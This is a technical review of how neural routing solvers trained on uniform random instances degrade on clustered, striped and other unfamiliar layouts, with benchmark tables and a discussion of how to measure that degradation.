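# How learned heuristics degrade on inputs unlike their training distribution: evidence from neural combinatorial optimisation

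## Routing problems, learned solvers and the generators they are trained on

Neural combinatorial optimisation trains neural networks to solve problems whose answer is one choice from a finite but enormous set, such as the order in which a van should visit a hundred addresses. Much of the work concerns routing. The network trains on millions of small random problems and can then produce a route for a new one in well under a second, using rules it has learned. A program generates the training problems, usually by scattering points evenly over a square. Real customers are not spread so evenly, and learned solvers tend to produce worse routes when the points form clusters or stripes.

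An *instance* is a single problem to solve, such as a list of 100 city coordinates, and its *layout* is the spatial pattern of its points. A *generator* is a procedure that produces random instances and so defines a distribution over them. An instance is *in-distribution* for a solver if it comes from the generator that produced the solver's training instances, and *out-of-distribution* otherwise. A *learned solver* learns all or part of its decision rule through training, while a *classical solver* follows rules that people designed.

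### The problems and how to score an answer

In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), a solver receives a set of points and must return the shortest round trip that visits each point once. Here the points lie in a plane, with straight-line distances between them. With 100 points there are about $4.7 \times 10^{155}$ different round trips.

The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand for each customer and vehicles of limited capacity. A solution splits the customers into routes that start and end at the depot, and the total demand on each route cannot exceed the vehicle's capacity. The aim is to minimise the total distance. In the version with time windows (CVRPTW), service at each customer must also begin within a given interval. A vehicle that arrives early must wait, and a late arrival makes the route invalid.

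All three problems are NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that finds the optimal solution to every instance in time polynomial in the number of points. Solvers that guarantee an optimal solution can therefore become impractically slow as instances grow, and faster solvers work without that guarantee.

Classical solvers range from simple heuristics to exact methods. Nearest neighbour always goes to the closest unvisited point. Random insertion takes the points in random order and inserts each one where it adds the least length to the partial tour. LKH, Keld Helsgaun's local search, finds far better tours than either. It starts from a complete tour and repeatedly exchanges several edges at once for better ones. EAX is an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of tours and combines edges from two parents. Bossek, Kerschke and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Diverse TSP Instances by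 Means of Novel and Creative Mutation Operators*, call LKH and EAX the state of the art among TSP solvers that don't guarantee an optimal tour. HGS, a hybrid genetic search by Thibaut Vidal and colleagues, has a similar role for the CVRP. Concorde solves the TSP exactly and proves that its tour is the shortest. Its worst-case running time is exponential, but this hardly matters at the sizes common in this research. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, report that it solved 10,000 instances of 100 cities in three minutes, with 32 running in parallel.

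Because the best answer is so often available, a solver's error has an exact size. The usual measure is the optimality gap,

$$\text{gap} = 100\% \times \frac{L_{\text{solver}} - L_{\text{best}}}{L_{\text{best}}},$$

where $L_{\text{solver}}$ is the length of the solver's answer and $L_{\text{best}}$ that of the optimal or best-known one. On the 100-city instances of Kool and colleagues, the optimal tour had an average length of 7.76 and the nearest-neighbour tour 9.68. The gap is (9.68 − 7.76) / 7.76, or about 25%. Random insertion came to just under 10%.

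For the CVRP, the reference solutions are less reliable. *POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) notes that no algorithm could find optimal solutions to 10,000 random CVRP instances in reasonable time, so it measures gaps against LKH3, the version of LKH that handles vehicle routing. These gaps can be negative because LKH3's solutions are not always optimal. *MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of −0.93% for the learned solver POMO on uniform instances with 100 customers, where LKH3 was capped at 100 trials and stopped before reaching the optimum.

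### How a constructive neural solver builds a tour

The most common kind of learned solver, like nearest neighbour, builds a route by starting at one point and appending the others one at a time. At each step, a network scores all the candidates, and the solver appends the one with the highest score rather than the closest one. The Attention Model of Kool and colleagues is the standard example, and many later solvers build on it.

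Its first part, the encoder, turns each point into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. A learned linear map computes an initial embedding from the point's two coordinates. Each of several attention layers then adds a weighted mix of information from the other points, using weights that the network computes from the embeddings. The final embedding therefore depends on the whole layout as well as the point's own position. The encoder runs once per instance.

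The decoder runs once per step. It combines the average of all embeddings with those of the first and the most recent point of the tour, and computes from them a query vector $q$. Each point $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, computed from its embedding. The score of point $j$, and the probability that it comes next, are

$$u_j = 10 \tanh\!\left(\frac{q^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_i e^{u_i}},$$

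where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The second formula, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. Before it applies, the solver masks the points already in the tour: it sets their scores to minus infinity, so that their probability is zero. (For the CVRP the mask also excludes customers whose demand no longer fits into the vehicle.) The solver appends a point, updates the query and repeats until every point is in the tour.

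Taking the top-scored point at every step is *greedy decoding*. A solver can also sample many tours from the probabilities and keep the shortest. POMO, which uses the network of the Attention Model, does something better than sampling: it builds one greedy tour from each possible starting point and keeps the best, which is *multi-start decoding*. Kwon and colleagues then repeat the whole procedure on eight flipped and rotated copies of the instance. Both papers tested on 10,000 uniform instances of 100 cities:

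| Solver | Mean length | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 9.68 | 24.73% | Kool and colleagues |
| Random insertion | 8.52 | 9.69% | Kool and colleagues |
| Attention Model, greedy | 8.12 | 4.53% | Kool and colleagues |
| Attention Model, best of 1,280 samples | 7.94 | 2.26% | Kool and colleagues |
| POMO, one greedy tour | 7.84 | 1.07% | Kwon and colleagues |
| POMO, multi-start | 7.80 | 0.46% | Kwon and colleagues |
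| POMO, multi-start on eight copies | 7.77 | 0.14% | Kwon and colleagues |

The gain in the last row is possible because the encoder starts from raw coordinates, so the position and orientation of the points on the square affect the tour the network produces. A rotated map is the same TSP with the same optimal tour, and a network whose choices depended only on the distances between points would give the same result for all eight copies.

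### Training by trial and by example

Reinforcement learning needs no solved instances, only a way to measure a tour. The quantity to minimise is the expected tour length,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\,[L(\pi)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $s$ for an instance from the generator's distribution $P$, and $\pi$ for a tour that the solver samples. The usual algorithm, REINFORCE, samples a tour and compares its length with a baseline for the same instance. If the tour is shorter than the baseline, the weights shift so that its steps become more probable, and if it is longer they become less probable. Kool and colleagues used as baseline the greedy tour of the best network so far. Kwon and colleagues sample one tour from each starting point and use their average length. That change in training mattered a good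 deal: with the same network and one greedy tour per instance, the gap on 100 cities was 3.51% after training with the older baseline and 1.07% after training with theirs.

The other method is imitation, or supervised learning. A strong classical solver first produces near-optimal tours for a large set of instances, and training then raises the probability that the network assigns to each next point in those tours. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that imitation learns efficiently, but the learned solver is unlikely to surpass the one it imitates. According to the survey, reinforcement learning does not have this limit but uses much more memory, because it must store whole sequences of decisions.

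Either way, the generator determines which instances the network is trained on. The expectation in the formula above is taken over $P$, so a bad tour on an instance that $P$ almost never produces has almost no effect on the training objective. Kool and colleagues trained for 100 epochs of 1.28 million instances each, all generated on the fly. The network can hardly have memorised individual instances out of 128 million, and a test on new instances from the same generator will confirm this. That test cannot show, however, how far the weights have been fitted to regularities of the generator.

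Fitting a solver to a distribution was deliberate. Kool and colleagues open their paper with a scientist planning a route between conference posters, who expects the posters to stand in a regular arrangement and wants an algorithm for that type of instance rather than for any instance. Problems arise when the instances to solve come from a different distribution.

### Where the network sits in the solver

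The Attention Model and POMO have a heavy encoder and a light decoder. They do nearly all their computation before the first move, and every later decision uses the same fixed embeddings. LEHD ("light encoder, heavy decoder"), a 2023 solver by Fu Luo and colleagues, has the reverse design. Its decoder has several attention layers and recomputes how the remaining points relate to one another at each step. Each step therefore takes more computation, and reinforcement learning would need a great deal of memory, so LEHD learns by imitation. The heavier decoder affects how the solver performs on unfamiliar layouts.

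An improvement solver starts with a complete tour and changes it. *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) singles out DACT as the strongest improvement solver of its time. DACT's network repeatedly picks a pair of points, and a fixed operation such as 2-opt (which removes two edges and reconnects the pieces the other way round) changes the tour there. Improvement solvers usually find shorter tours than the constructive solvers of 2022 did, but take longer.

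In a hybrid, a classical solver does most of the search and a network makes one of its decisions. LKH searches only a short list of candidate edges at each point, and NeuroLKH builds that list from a network's scores for the edges. The neural large neighbourhood search that Liu and colleagues describe repeatedly removes part of a CVRP solution and uses a network to repair it. Hybrids would probably suffer less from a poor network, since the classical search can make up for some bad suggestions.

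Heatmap solvers process the whole instance in a single pass instead of building a tour step by step. The network gives every edge a probability of belonging to the optimal tour, and a separate search then assembles a valid tour from the likely edges. Ba and colleagues point out that this is fast but treats the edges as independent of each other, which can lower solution quality. Diffusion solvers produce the same kind of heatmap in many small steps, starting from random noise and removing a little each time. With both kinds of solver, it takes some care to separate the network's contribution to a good result from the search's.

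### Generators

The standard generator for the TSP draws each coordinate uniformly between 0 and 1. Kwon and colleagues describe the usual generator for the CVRP, which places the depot and customers uniformly at random in the unit square and draws each demand from the whole numbers 1 to 9 with equal probability. For instances with 100 customers, the vehicle's capacity is 50. Since the average demand is 5, a full vehicle serves about ten customers in practically every training instance.

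The convention spread because later papers reused earlier set-ups. Kool and colleagues took their CVRP datasets from an earlier paper, Kwon and colleagues adopted the set-up of Kool and colleagues, and anyone comparing a new solver with POMO had good reason to keep it. Uniform points are also free and unlimited, but there is no technical need to use them. *RL4CO* (Berto, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library in which the generator is an interchangeable module, with options that include clusters and mixtures of Gaussians as well as the uniform square.

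When researchers do test on other layouts, they mostly borrow from Bossek and colleagues, who had a different purpose. They wanted TSP instances that would separate EAX from LKH, and found uniform and clustered instances too much alike to do it. So they wrote operations that take a uniform set of points and disturb it, with the dense groups, empty areas and lattices of microchip design in mind. *Combinatorial Optimization with Policy Adaptation using Latent Space Search* (2023) uses nine of them to make out-of-distribution instances for learned solvers. Yi and colleagues call explosion, implosion, expansion and grid the de facto standard for such tests, and yet in their own benchmark the same names stand for different procedures:

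| Layout | Bossek and colleagues | Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | A random selection of points moves to a bell-shaped cloud around one centre | Nearly all points belong to clusters, for example eight tight ones |
| Explosion | Points within a radius *r* of a random centre move out beyond *r* and leave a hole | A region such as a circle, star or ring stays empty or sparse |
| Implosion | Points within *r* of a random centre move towards it | 30% of points fall in a dense hotspot, the rest are uniform |
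| Expansion | Points in a band along a random line move out of it sideways | A deformation stretches, shears or folds the whole square |
| Grid | Points inside a random box line up in a lattice, the others stay | All 100 points start from a 10 × 10 lattice, with small shifts |

The original operations can be quite mild. When Bossek and colleagues evolved instances, they kept *r* between 0.1 and 0.4. A disc of radius 0.1 covers about 3% of the square and one of radius 0.4 about half, so an "exploded" instance may be a uniform one with a small hole in it. Implosion moves a point at most a fraction *r* of the way to the centre. Bossek and colleagues applied up to 1,000 operations in succession to get their varied layouts. A solver that copes well with one explosion has therefore passed an easy test. Results for layouts with the same name are comparable across papers only if the layouts were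 generated in the same way.

The term "clustered" is even less precise. *Few-shots Parallel Algorithm Portfolio Construction via Co-evolution* (2020) lists a clustered generator, with four to eight clusters, separately from the cluster operation in the table.

### Instance libraries

Libraries of fixed instances let everyone test on the same problems. The classic one for the TSP is TSPLIB, which Gerhard Reinelt published in 1991. Its instances range from 14 to 85,900 points and include maps of real cities and patterns of holes to drill in circuit boards. The optimal tour lengths of its symmetric instances are known.

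Its counterpart for the CVRP is CVRPLib. Most papers use its X set, which has 100 instances of 100 to 1,000 customers. Uchoa, Pecin and colleagues (2014) introduced the set in *New Benchmark Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* because the older sets had become too easy, or were too artificial or too homogeneous. According to CVRPLib, the instances vary in depot position (random, central or in a corner), customer layout (random, clustered or half of each) and demand pattern (seven types). Route length varies too. The X instances also came from a generator, though a much more varied one, so Yi and colleagues are wrong about this set when they describe CVRPLib as a real-world benchmark whose instances did not come from a parametric distribution.

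*The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* (Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 of the 100 X instances have proven optima, and that no one has improved the best-known solutions to the others since June 2021. Experts believe that the few best-known solutions that are not optimal are within 0.01% of the optimum, so for X the gap to the best-known solution is practically the gap to the optimum. The best-known solutions are less certain for the new XL set, whose instances have 1,000 to 10,000 customers. In a 30-day competition, entrants submitted 1,932 improvements to the set's starting solutions, and the largest final gain on any instance was about 0.4%. That is small compared with the gaps of most learned solvers at this size, but it would matter when comparing strong classical solvers.

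The usual instances for routing problems with time windows are the 56 that Marius Solomon created in the 1980s, each with 100 customers. NEO, a research group at the University of Málaga, also hosts Homberger's extension, which has instances with 200 to 1,000 customers, divided into clustered, uniform and mixed types.

The XML100 set suits learned solvers particularly well. It has 10,000 instances, all with known optimal solutions and exactly 100 customers, the size on which many networks train. CVRPLib's *XML100 Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* sorts them into 378 groups by depot, layout, demand and route length, so a researcher can change one attribute and hold the others fixed. The set comes with a generator for similar training instances. Queiroga and colleagues observe that papers on learned solvers use XML100 less systematically than the X set, and attribute this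 to inertia.

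## How degradation is measured

The optimality gap on a new layout is an exact number, but it can increase for two reasons. The solver may choose badly because the layout is unfamiliar, or solvers of its kind may handle these instances badly even after training on them. *Degradation* is the loss caused by the change of generator alone, and isolating it requires comparing the gap with a baseline.

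### Four quantities

Liu and colleagues (2022) trained three POMO networks on instances of 100 points. One was trained on uniform points, one on points scattered around ten centres, and one on an equal mixture of the two. All three then solved 10,000 uniform instances, using multi-start decoding on eight copies of each instance, and Concorde computed the optimal tours. The network trained on uniform points is the *specialist*, meaning the same learned solver trained on the test distribution.

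| Training data | Gap on uniform instances | Difference from the specialist | Ratio to the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (specialist) | 0.1278% | 0 | 1 |
| Half uniform, half clustered | 0.2420% | 0.1142 points | 1.9 |
| Clustered | 0.9234% | 0.7956 points | 7.2 |

A paper could report any of four quantities for the network in the last row. The first is the raw gap, 0.9234%. The second is the increase over the network's in-distribution gap, which was 0.1405% on clustered instances, giving an increase of 0.7829 percentage points. The third is the difference from the specialist's gap, 0.7956 percentage points, or about 800 metres on a round trip of 100 kilometres. The fourth is the difference from a classical solver with the same running time, which depends on the solver as much as on the network.

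Only the distance to the specialist measures degradation. Write $g(A,B)$ for the average gap of a solver that trained on distribution $A$ and solves instances from $B$. The rise over the in-distribution gap then splits into two parts:

$$g(A,B) - g(A,A) = \underbrace{g(A,B) - g(B,B)}_{\text{degradation}} + \underbrace{g(B,B) - g(A,A)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

In the example, the rise in the gap (0.7829) is the degradation (0.7956) plus a difficulty term (−0.0127). The difficulty term is tiny because POMO learned both layouts about equally well, so here the rise would have been a good substitute for degradation. It would be a poor one for the improvement solver DACT, whose specialists had gaps of 0.66% on uniform instances and 1.22% on clustered ones in the same study. Even if a DACT solver trained on uniform points matched the clustered specialist on clustered ones, and so had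 not degraded, its gap would rise by 0.56 percentage points.

The discrepancy is larger in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026). With one greedy tour per instance, POMO trained on uniform points had a gap of 0.85% on uniform 100-city instances and 7.00% on clustered ones. After retraining on clustered data, its gap on the clustered instances was 2.61%. The original model's gap was therefore 6.15 percentage points higher on clustered instances than on uniform ones, but only 4.39 points higher than the retrained model's, so more than a quarter of the apparent degradation would have been present without any distribution shift.

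That reading assumes that the specialist performs well. The comparison isolates the effect of the training data only if both networks have the same design, amount of training and decoding method. Askari and colleagues used published weights for the uniform network but retrained the clustered one themselves. When each network is tested on the kind of data it was trained on, the clustered network's gap is three times the uniform network's, whereas the two specialists of Liu and colleagues had nearly equal gaps. The clustered instances may have been harder, but if the retrained network had too little training, the true degradation is larger than 4.39 points.

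Training a specialist also requires a generator that can produce many instances of the same kind. A single TSPLIB map doesn't come with one, so results on instance libraries are usually reported as raw gaps, and the test instances often differ from the training data in size as well as layout. For example, *Graph Neural Network Guided Local Search for the Traveling Salesperson Problem* (2021) tested solvers trained on random 100-city instances against 29 TSPLIB instances with 50 to 200 cities. *Genetic Curriculum Learning for Distribution Generalization on the Travelling Salesman Problem* introduces a test set, TSPLib50, to provide realistic layouts without also varying the size.

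The comparison with a classical solver is more practical, because it helps decide which program to run. On uniform instances, Liu and colleagues stopped LKH as soon as its tours were as good as POMO's, which took 263 seconds for the whole test set on 32 processor threads. POMO needed 13 seconds on a graphics card, or 88 with the eight copies. They timed POMO this way only on layouts it had trained on. A change of layout hardly affects POMO's running time, which depends mainly on the number of points, but it lowers the quality that LKH has to match. POMO's advantage should therefore shrink, though by how much depends on how quickly LKH reaches a gap of, say, 0.9%. That can be read from a curve of gap against computing time, but not from a single pair of numbers. *Graph Neural Network Guided Local Search* plots such curves for several learned solvers on instances larger than those they trained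 on.

### Hardness and unfamiliarity

An unfamiliar layout can be easier than the one a solver trained on. Yi and colleagues tested five TSP solvers that had seen only uniform points. Besides POMO and LEHD, these were ELG, which adds a separate policy for the local neighbourhood, INViT, another solver designed to generalise, and their own MixRoute, a version of POMO with different normalisation layers. The explosion layouts, which are uniform apart from a hole or thinned-out region, gave four of the five a smaller gap:

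| Solver | Uniform | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.88% | 0.77% |
| LEHD | 0.57% | 0.50% |
| ELG | 0.66% | 0.57% |
| MixRoute | 0.54% | 0.45% |
| INViT | 3.80% | 3.85% |

The differences are small, and each test set has only 128 instances. All the solvers faced the same instances, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be. Still, these results give no evidence that explosion is harder. The solvers may have degraded on it, because a specialist for explosion might have done better, but Yi and colleagues did not train one.

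Askari and colleagues found the reverse order, with POMO's gap at 2.12% on their explosion instances and 0.85% on uniform ones. They used different decoding, and their explosion layouts may also have been different.

It would help to have a measure of hardness that does not depend on any solver. The crudest is size: *Improving Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based TSP Solvers* (2021) orders its training instances by the number of cities, from 10 to 50. This cannot distinguish one layout from another. Min and Gomes (2024), in *On Size and Hardness Generalization in Unsupervised Learning*, take up a parameter that Ian Gent and Toby Walsh proposed in 1996,

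$$\tau = \frac{L_{\text{opt}}}{\sqrt{nA}},$$

where $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the optimal tour, $n$ the number of cities and $A$ the area they cover. The idea comes from phase transitions in logic problems. A problem with very few constraints is easy to satisfy, one with very many is easy to recognise as impossible, and the hard cases lie at the boundary. For the TSP, Gent and Walsh put the boundary near 0.78. With 1,000 cities, Min and Gomes obtained a $\tau$ of 0.75 for uniform points, 0.72 for implosion, 0.56 for explosion and 0.48 for expansion, and ranked the layouts from hard to easy in that order.

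They then trained a heatmap solver on each layout. On 1,000-city test instances, with five candidate edges per city, the gap was 1.41% after training on either uniform or implosion instances, 1.53% after explosion and 1.58% after expansion. Min and Gomes conclude that training on harder instances helps. But $\tau$ is the optimal tour length, corrected for the number of cities and the area. Clustering points shortens the tour, so among these four layouts a high $\tau$ mostly means that the points fill the square evenly. The test instances seem to have been uniform too, since their average optimal tour of 23.12 gives a $\tau$ of 0.73 in a unit square. The networks trained on "hard" instances had therefore also trained on the data most like the test instances, and the experiment cannot show whether hardness or similarity explains their smaller gaps. With 20 candidate edges per city, all four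 gaps were between 1.16% and 1.19%, and expansion, supposedly the easiest layout, had the second smallest.

$\tau$ also does not predict where learned solvers do badly. Expansion has the lowest $\tau$ of the four, but POMO's gap on layouts of that name was 1.30% in tests by Yi and colleagues and 4.59% in tests by Askari and colleagues. Both figures are well above its gap on uniform layouts in the same tests.

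There may be no ranking of layouts by difficulty that holds for every solver, even among classical solvers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 points, LKH's average gap was about five times as large on clustered instances as on uniform ones, while EAX's was less than half as large. The ranking also varies among learned solvers. The clustered specialists that Askari and colleagues trained had gaps of 2.61% for POMO, compared with its uniform gap of 0.85%, and 0.45% for LEHD, compared with its uniform gap of 0.57%.

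Hardness is therefore better defined relative to a solver, and the specialist's gap $g(B,B)$ is a reasonable definition. The raw gap $g(A,B)$ is unsuitable because it counts an instance as hard whenever the solver has not learned to handle it. Adversarial testing searches for instances with a large gap, so it may well find unfamiliar ones that a little training would make easy.

### References that stop early

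All of these measures need a reliable $L_{\text{best}}$. This is rarely a problem for the TSP with 100 cities, where LKH came within 0.005% of the optimum in the tests of Liu and colleagues. On the CVRP, the capped LKH3 of Yi and colleagues is much less accurate, and its error varies with the layout. On uniform instances MixRoute's gap is −1.03%, so LKH3's solutions were on average at least 1% longer than the best possible ones. On a "thin ring", where all customers lie along a narrow circular band, the gap is −3.26%, so LKH3's solutions were on average at least 3.4% too long. The difference between the two gaps therefore reflects changes in LKH3's error as well as in the network's.

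The specialist comparison is much less sensitive to this, because both solvers face the same instances and the same reference. Suppose the true gaps are 2% for the specialist and 5% for the shifted solver, and the reference is 1% too long. The measured gaps are then 0.99% and 3.96%. The difference falls only from 3 percentage points to 2.97, but the ratio rises from 2.5 to 4. Ratios become meaningless once a gap is negative, and they can mislead when gaps are very small. For example, the hybrid NeuroLKH had a gap of 0.0021% as a clustered specialist and 0.0004% as a uniform one. The first gap is about five times the second, but the difference is too small to notice in a delivery schedule.

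Even an exact solver can be a faulty reference. Min and Gomes list a gap of −0.14% for the exact solver Gurobi relative to Concorde on 200 cities, which means Gurobi's reported tours were shorter. No tour can be shorter than the optimal one, so the two programs cannot have solved exactly the same problem. Rounded distances are one possible cause.

### Averages with a bad tail

Yi and colleagues report an average CVRP gap of 7.11% for POMO over six ring-shaped layouts. The gap was 43.25% on the thin ring, 5.89% on a ring with most customers in one sector, and slightly below zero on the other four. The average does not describe POMO's behaviour on any of the six. Their average of 8.30% over eight striped layouts likewise includes a gap of 50.55% on a layout with two narrow lines of customers, where three quarters of the customers are on one line. On the other seven, the gap was between 0.63%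 and 7.11%.

Such averages depend heavily on how many extreme layouts the benchmark includes. The median, the worst case and the spread across individual instances would be more informative. Liu and colleagues show this spread in box plots. Averages can also understate the benefit of a remedy that mainly helps on the worst instances. *Genetic Curriculum Learning* reports that most of its improvement came from worst-case performance.

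### Decoding budgets and several specialists

Multi-start decoding and rotated copies shorten tours on any layout, but probably by different amounts. Askari and colleagues ran POMO on each instance in six orientations and recorded the difference between the largest and smallest gaps. With 100 cities, the average difference was 1.71 points on uniform instances and 11.61 on clustered ones. POMO's performance on clustered layouts therefore depends heavily on the map's orientation, and trying several orientations should recover a good part of the loss. Liu and colleagues' figure of 0.9234% already includes eight copies, so it probably understates how much the network's single choices had worsened.

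Greedy decoding is the better test of what the network has learned, and running the solver with its full budget shows the results a user would get. A paper can reasonably report either, as long as it compares solvers on the same budget.

Whether a method looks good can also depend on which specialist it is compared with. On uniform instances in the example at the start, the network trained on the mixture has about a quarter of the clustered specialist's gap but nearly twice the uniform specialist's. A paper could correctly present the first figure as a success for mixed training and the second as a drawback. A single network is at a disadvantage against several specialists, each tested on its home distribution, because the specialists together have several times as many weights and usually more training. Someone also has to know which specialist to use for each instance. Liu and colleagues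 suspect that the network lacks the capacity to handle both layouts. However, half of the mixed training set was clustered, so the network may have seen too few uniform instances.

### Two results for POMO on clustered points

Askari and colleagues report a 7.00% gap for POMO on clustered TSP instances with 100 cities, building one greedy tour per instance. Yi and colleagues report a 3.89% gap using multi-start decoding.

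Decoding alone could account for the difference, but the size of its effect here is uncertain. In the tests of Kwon and colleagues, multi-start decoding cut POMO's gap on uniform instances by more than half. The same proportional cut would reduce 7.00% to about 3.0%, below the figure of Yi and colleagues. But on uniform instances, the two papers being compared report nearly equal gaps, 0.85% with greedy decoding and 0.88% with the supposedly stronger decoding. If multi-start decoding had its usual effect, the second gap should be about half the first. Something else must differ, such as the network weights or the test instances, so the reduction that Kwon and colleagues measured may well not apply here.

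The 3.1-point difference could also come from how the clustered instances were generated. Yi and colleagues average over six kinds of clusters. On the CVRP, where they report each kind separately, POMO's gap ranges from 1.99% for elongated clusters to 7.55% for layouts in which one cluster typically holds most of the customers. That range is wider than the 3.1-point difference. Askari and colleagues do not describe how they generated their clustered test instances, so it is unclear where in such a range they would fall.

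On the CVRP itself, the comparison is reversed. From uniform to clustered instances, POMO's gap rises by 2.5 points with the greedy decoding of Askari and colleagues and by 4.2 points in the tests of Yi and colleagues, whose larger decoding budget should have reduced the rise. Even this reversal is hard to interpret, because one paper measures the gap against HGS and the other against the capped LKH3. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require running the same POMO weights with both kinds of decoding on both sets of instances, against the same reference solutions.

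## Changing the layout, the demands and the constraints

In a 2022 experiment, Liu and colleagues trained POMO networks on uniform, clustered and mixed instances, changing the layout but keeping the number of points fixed. At 1,000 points they left out POMO, which scales poorly, and tested NeuroLKH and LKH. An automatic configuration tool had first tuned LKH's parameters on the instances used to train NeuroLKH.

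Tuning cut LKH's gap on clustered instances to about a fortieth of its untuned size. But LKH did worse on uniform instances when tuned on clustered ones than when tuned on uniform ones, and the reverse was also true. Fitting numerical settings to one kind of instance is therefore enough to cause degradation, even without a neural network. POMO and NeuroLKH showed the same pattern, though Liu and colleagues found the degradation far more severe in the learned solvers.

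### A benchmark of 179 test settings

That experiment had one kind of clustered layout. For MixRoute, Yi and colleagues built a much wider test in 2026, with nine families of layouts and 54 variants. Besides the customary explosion, implosion, expansion and grid, the families are:

- annulus, a ring of customers around the depot;
- beta, where customers crowd towards the edges, one corner or the centre;
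- Gaussian, a single bell-shaped cloud in the middle of the square;
- stripe, a set of vertical bands;
- cluster, with anything from two to nine groups.

The TSP, the CVRP and the CVRPTW each use the same 54 layouts, which makes 162 settings. The CVRP adds five demand patterns and five vehicle capacities, and the CVRPTW adds seven time-window patterns, for a total of 179 settings. Each layout is counted three times in this total, so there are 71 different shifts. Every test set has 128 instances with 100 customers.

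For the TSP, four solvers trained only on uniform points had these average gaps:

| Layout | POMO | LEHD | ELG | INViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (training) | 0.88% | 0.57% | 0.66% | 3.80% |
| Explosion | 0.77% | 0.50% | 0.57% | 3.85% |
| Annulus | 1.13% | 0.62% | 0.79% | 4.30% |
| Grid | 1.28% | 0.94% | 1.12% | 3.51% |
| Expansion | 1.30% | 0.64% | 0.79% | 3.88% |
| Implosion | 1.30% | 0.69% | 0.96% | 4.37% |
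| Gaussian | 1.55% | 0.73% | 1.03% | 4.13% |
| Beta | 1.86% | 5.71% | 1.03% | 4.15% |
| Stripe | 2.99% | 5.03% | 1.70% | 5.36% |
| Cluster | 3.89% | 1.62% | 2.45% | 5.90% |
| Average | 1.70% | 1.71% | 1.11% | 4.33% |

POMO's gap more than quadruples on clusters and more than triples on stripes. LEHD's gap on clusters is less than half of POMO's, and it is also smaller on seven of the other rows. However, LEHD's gap is three times POMO's on the beta layouts, and it is also larger on stripes. The two solvers have practically the same average gap. Without the beta and stripe families, LEHD would average 0.79% and POMO 1.51%, and LEHD would look clearly more robust. Which solver is better on new layouts therefore depends on which layouts the benchmark includes.

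Yi and colleagues report TSP results only by family, so LEHD's 5.71% could come from one or two of the six beta variants. LEHD may also have had a smaller decoding budget than POMO, which had 100 starting points to choose from. LEHD's 0.57% on uniform instances is the same figure Askari and colleagues measured with a single greedy tour.

How much a solver's gap rises is not enough to judge it by. INViT's worst gap is only about 1.6 times its gap on uniform instances, the smallest relative increase of the four solvers, but it still has the longest tours in nine of the ten rows.

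### Layouts in vehicle routing

On the CVRP, POMO's gap relative to the capped LKH3 is −0.93% on uniform instances and 3.25% on clusters. Its higher averages on the annulus and stripe families come mostly from its collapses on the thin ring and on the two narrow lines of unequal size. The stripe family makes it possible to see what produces a collapse, because Yi and colleagues varied three properties independently. Narrow bands are 0.04 wide on a square of side 1, and wide bands 0.20. POMO's gaps were:

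| Number of bands | Distribution of customers | Narrow bands | Wide bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal | 7.11% | 0.63% |
| 2 | 75% in one band | 50.55% | 2.02% |
| 8 | Equal | 1.20% | 1.36% |
| 8 | 75% in one band | 4.01% | 2.21% |

POMO's performance collapses only when customers lie on very few narrow lines and most are on the same line. Making those lines five times as wide removes nearly all of the loss. Splitting customers unequally has little effect when the bands are wide, and narrow lines do no harm when eight of them cover the square evenly.

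No other solver in the benchmark fails this badly on these layouts. On the two unequal lines, ELG's gap is 2.48% and LEHD's is 3.37%, and on the thin ring both find shorter routes than LKH3. MixRoute also trained on uniform points, and its gap on the two lines is 1.57%, so uniform training data can't be the whole cause. POMO's failure was also measured with only one set of weights, and a second training run might produce a network that fails on other layouts or on none. A separate POMO network that Yi and colleagues tested on the CVRPTW had an average gap of 4.99% over the six annulus variants, so a gap of 43% on any one of them is very unlikely.

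Apart from the two collapses, POMO does worst where most customers crowd into a small part of the square. Its gap is 12.29% when they concentrate strongly in one corner and 7.55% when one cluster holds most of them, but only 2.03% when they form eight tight clusters of equal size spread over the square. In the Gaussian family, the gap falls steadily from 3.86% to 1.87%, 1.38% and 1.16% as the standard deviation of the cloud grows from 0.1 to 0.4 and the layout approaches a uniform one. An uneven distribution of customers over the square therefore seems to hurt this solver more than the presence of clusters.

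POMO's average gap on the CVRP is 0.4% over the four customary families (explosion, implosion, expansion and grid) and 4.7% over the other five, so testing only the customary families would have missed almost all of this degradation. Even within expansion, the larger losses come from two variants that Yi and colleagues added, one that squeezes the square into a long strip (2.88%) and one that folds all customers to one side of the depot (2.83%).

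Askari and colleagues measured CVRP gaps against HGS, using greedy decoding. Across seven distributions with 100 customers, POMO's gap ranged from 2.98% to 5.49%, LEHD's from 4.09% to 5.05%, and the Attention Model's from 7.65% to 12.91%. All three models had their largest gap on clusters. The same shift degrades performance far more on the TSP, where it raised the Attention Model's gap from 4.35% to 41.40%.

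### Demands

Yi and colleagues kept the usual demands of 1 to 9 but made some more likely than others. In one pattern most demands are small, with an average of 3.67, and in its mirror image most are large, with an average of 6.34. Another concentrates demands around 5. In the remaining two, demands near 1 and 9 are more likely, and one of these has no demands of 4, 5 or 6. POMO's gaps on the five patterns range from 1.17% to 1.77%.

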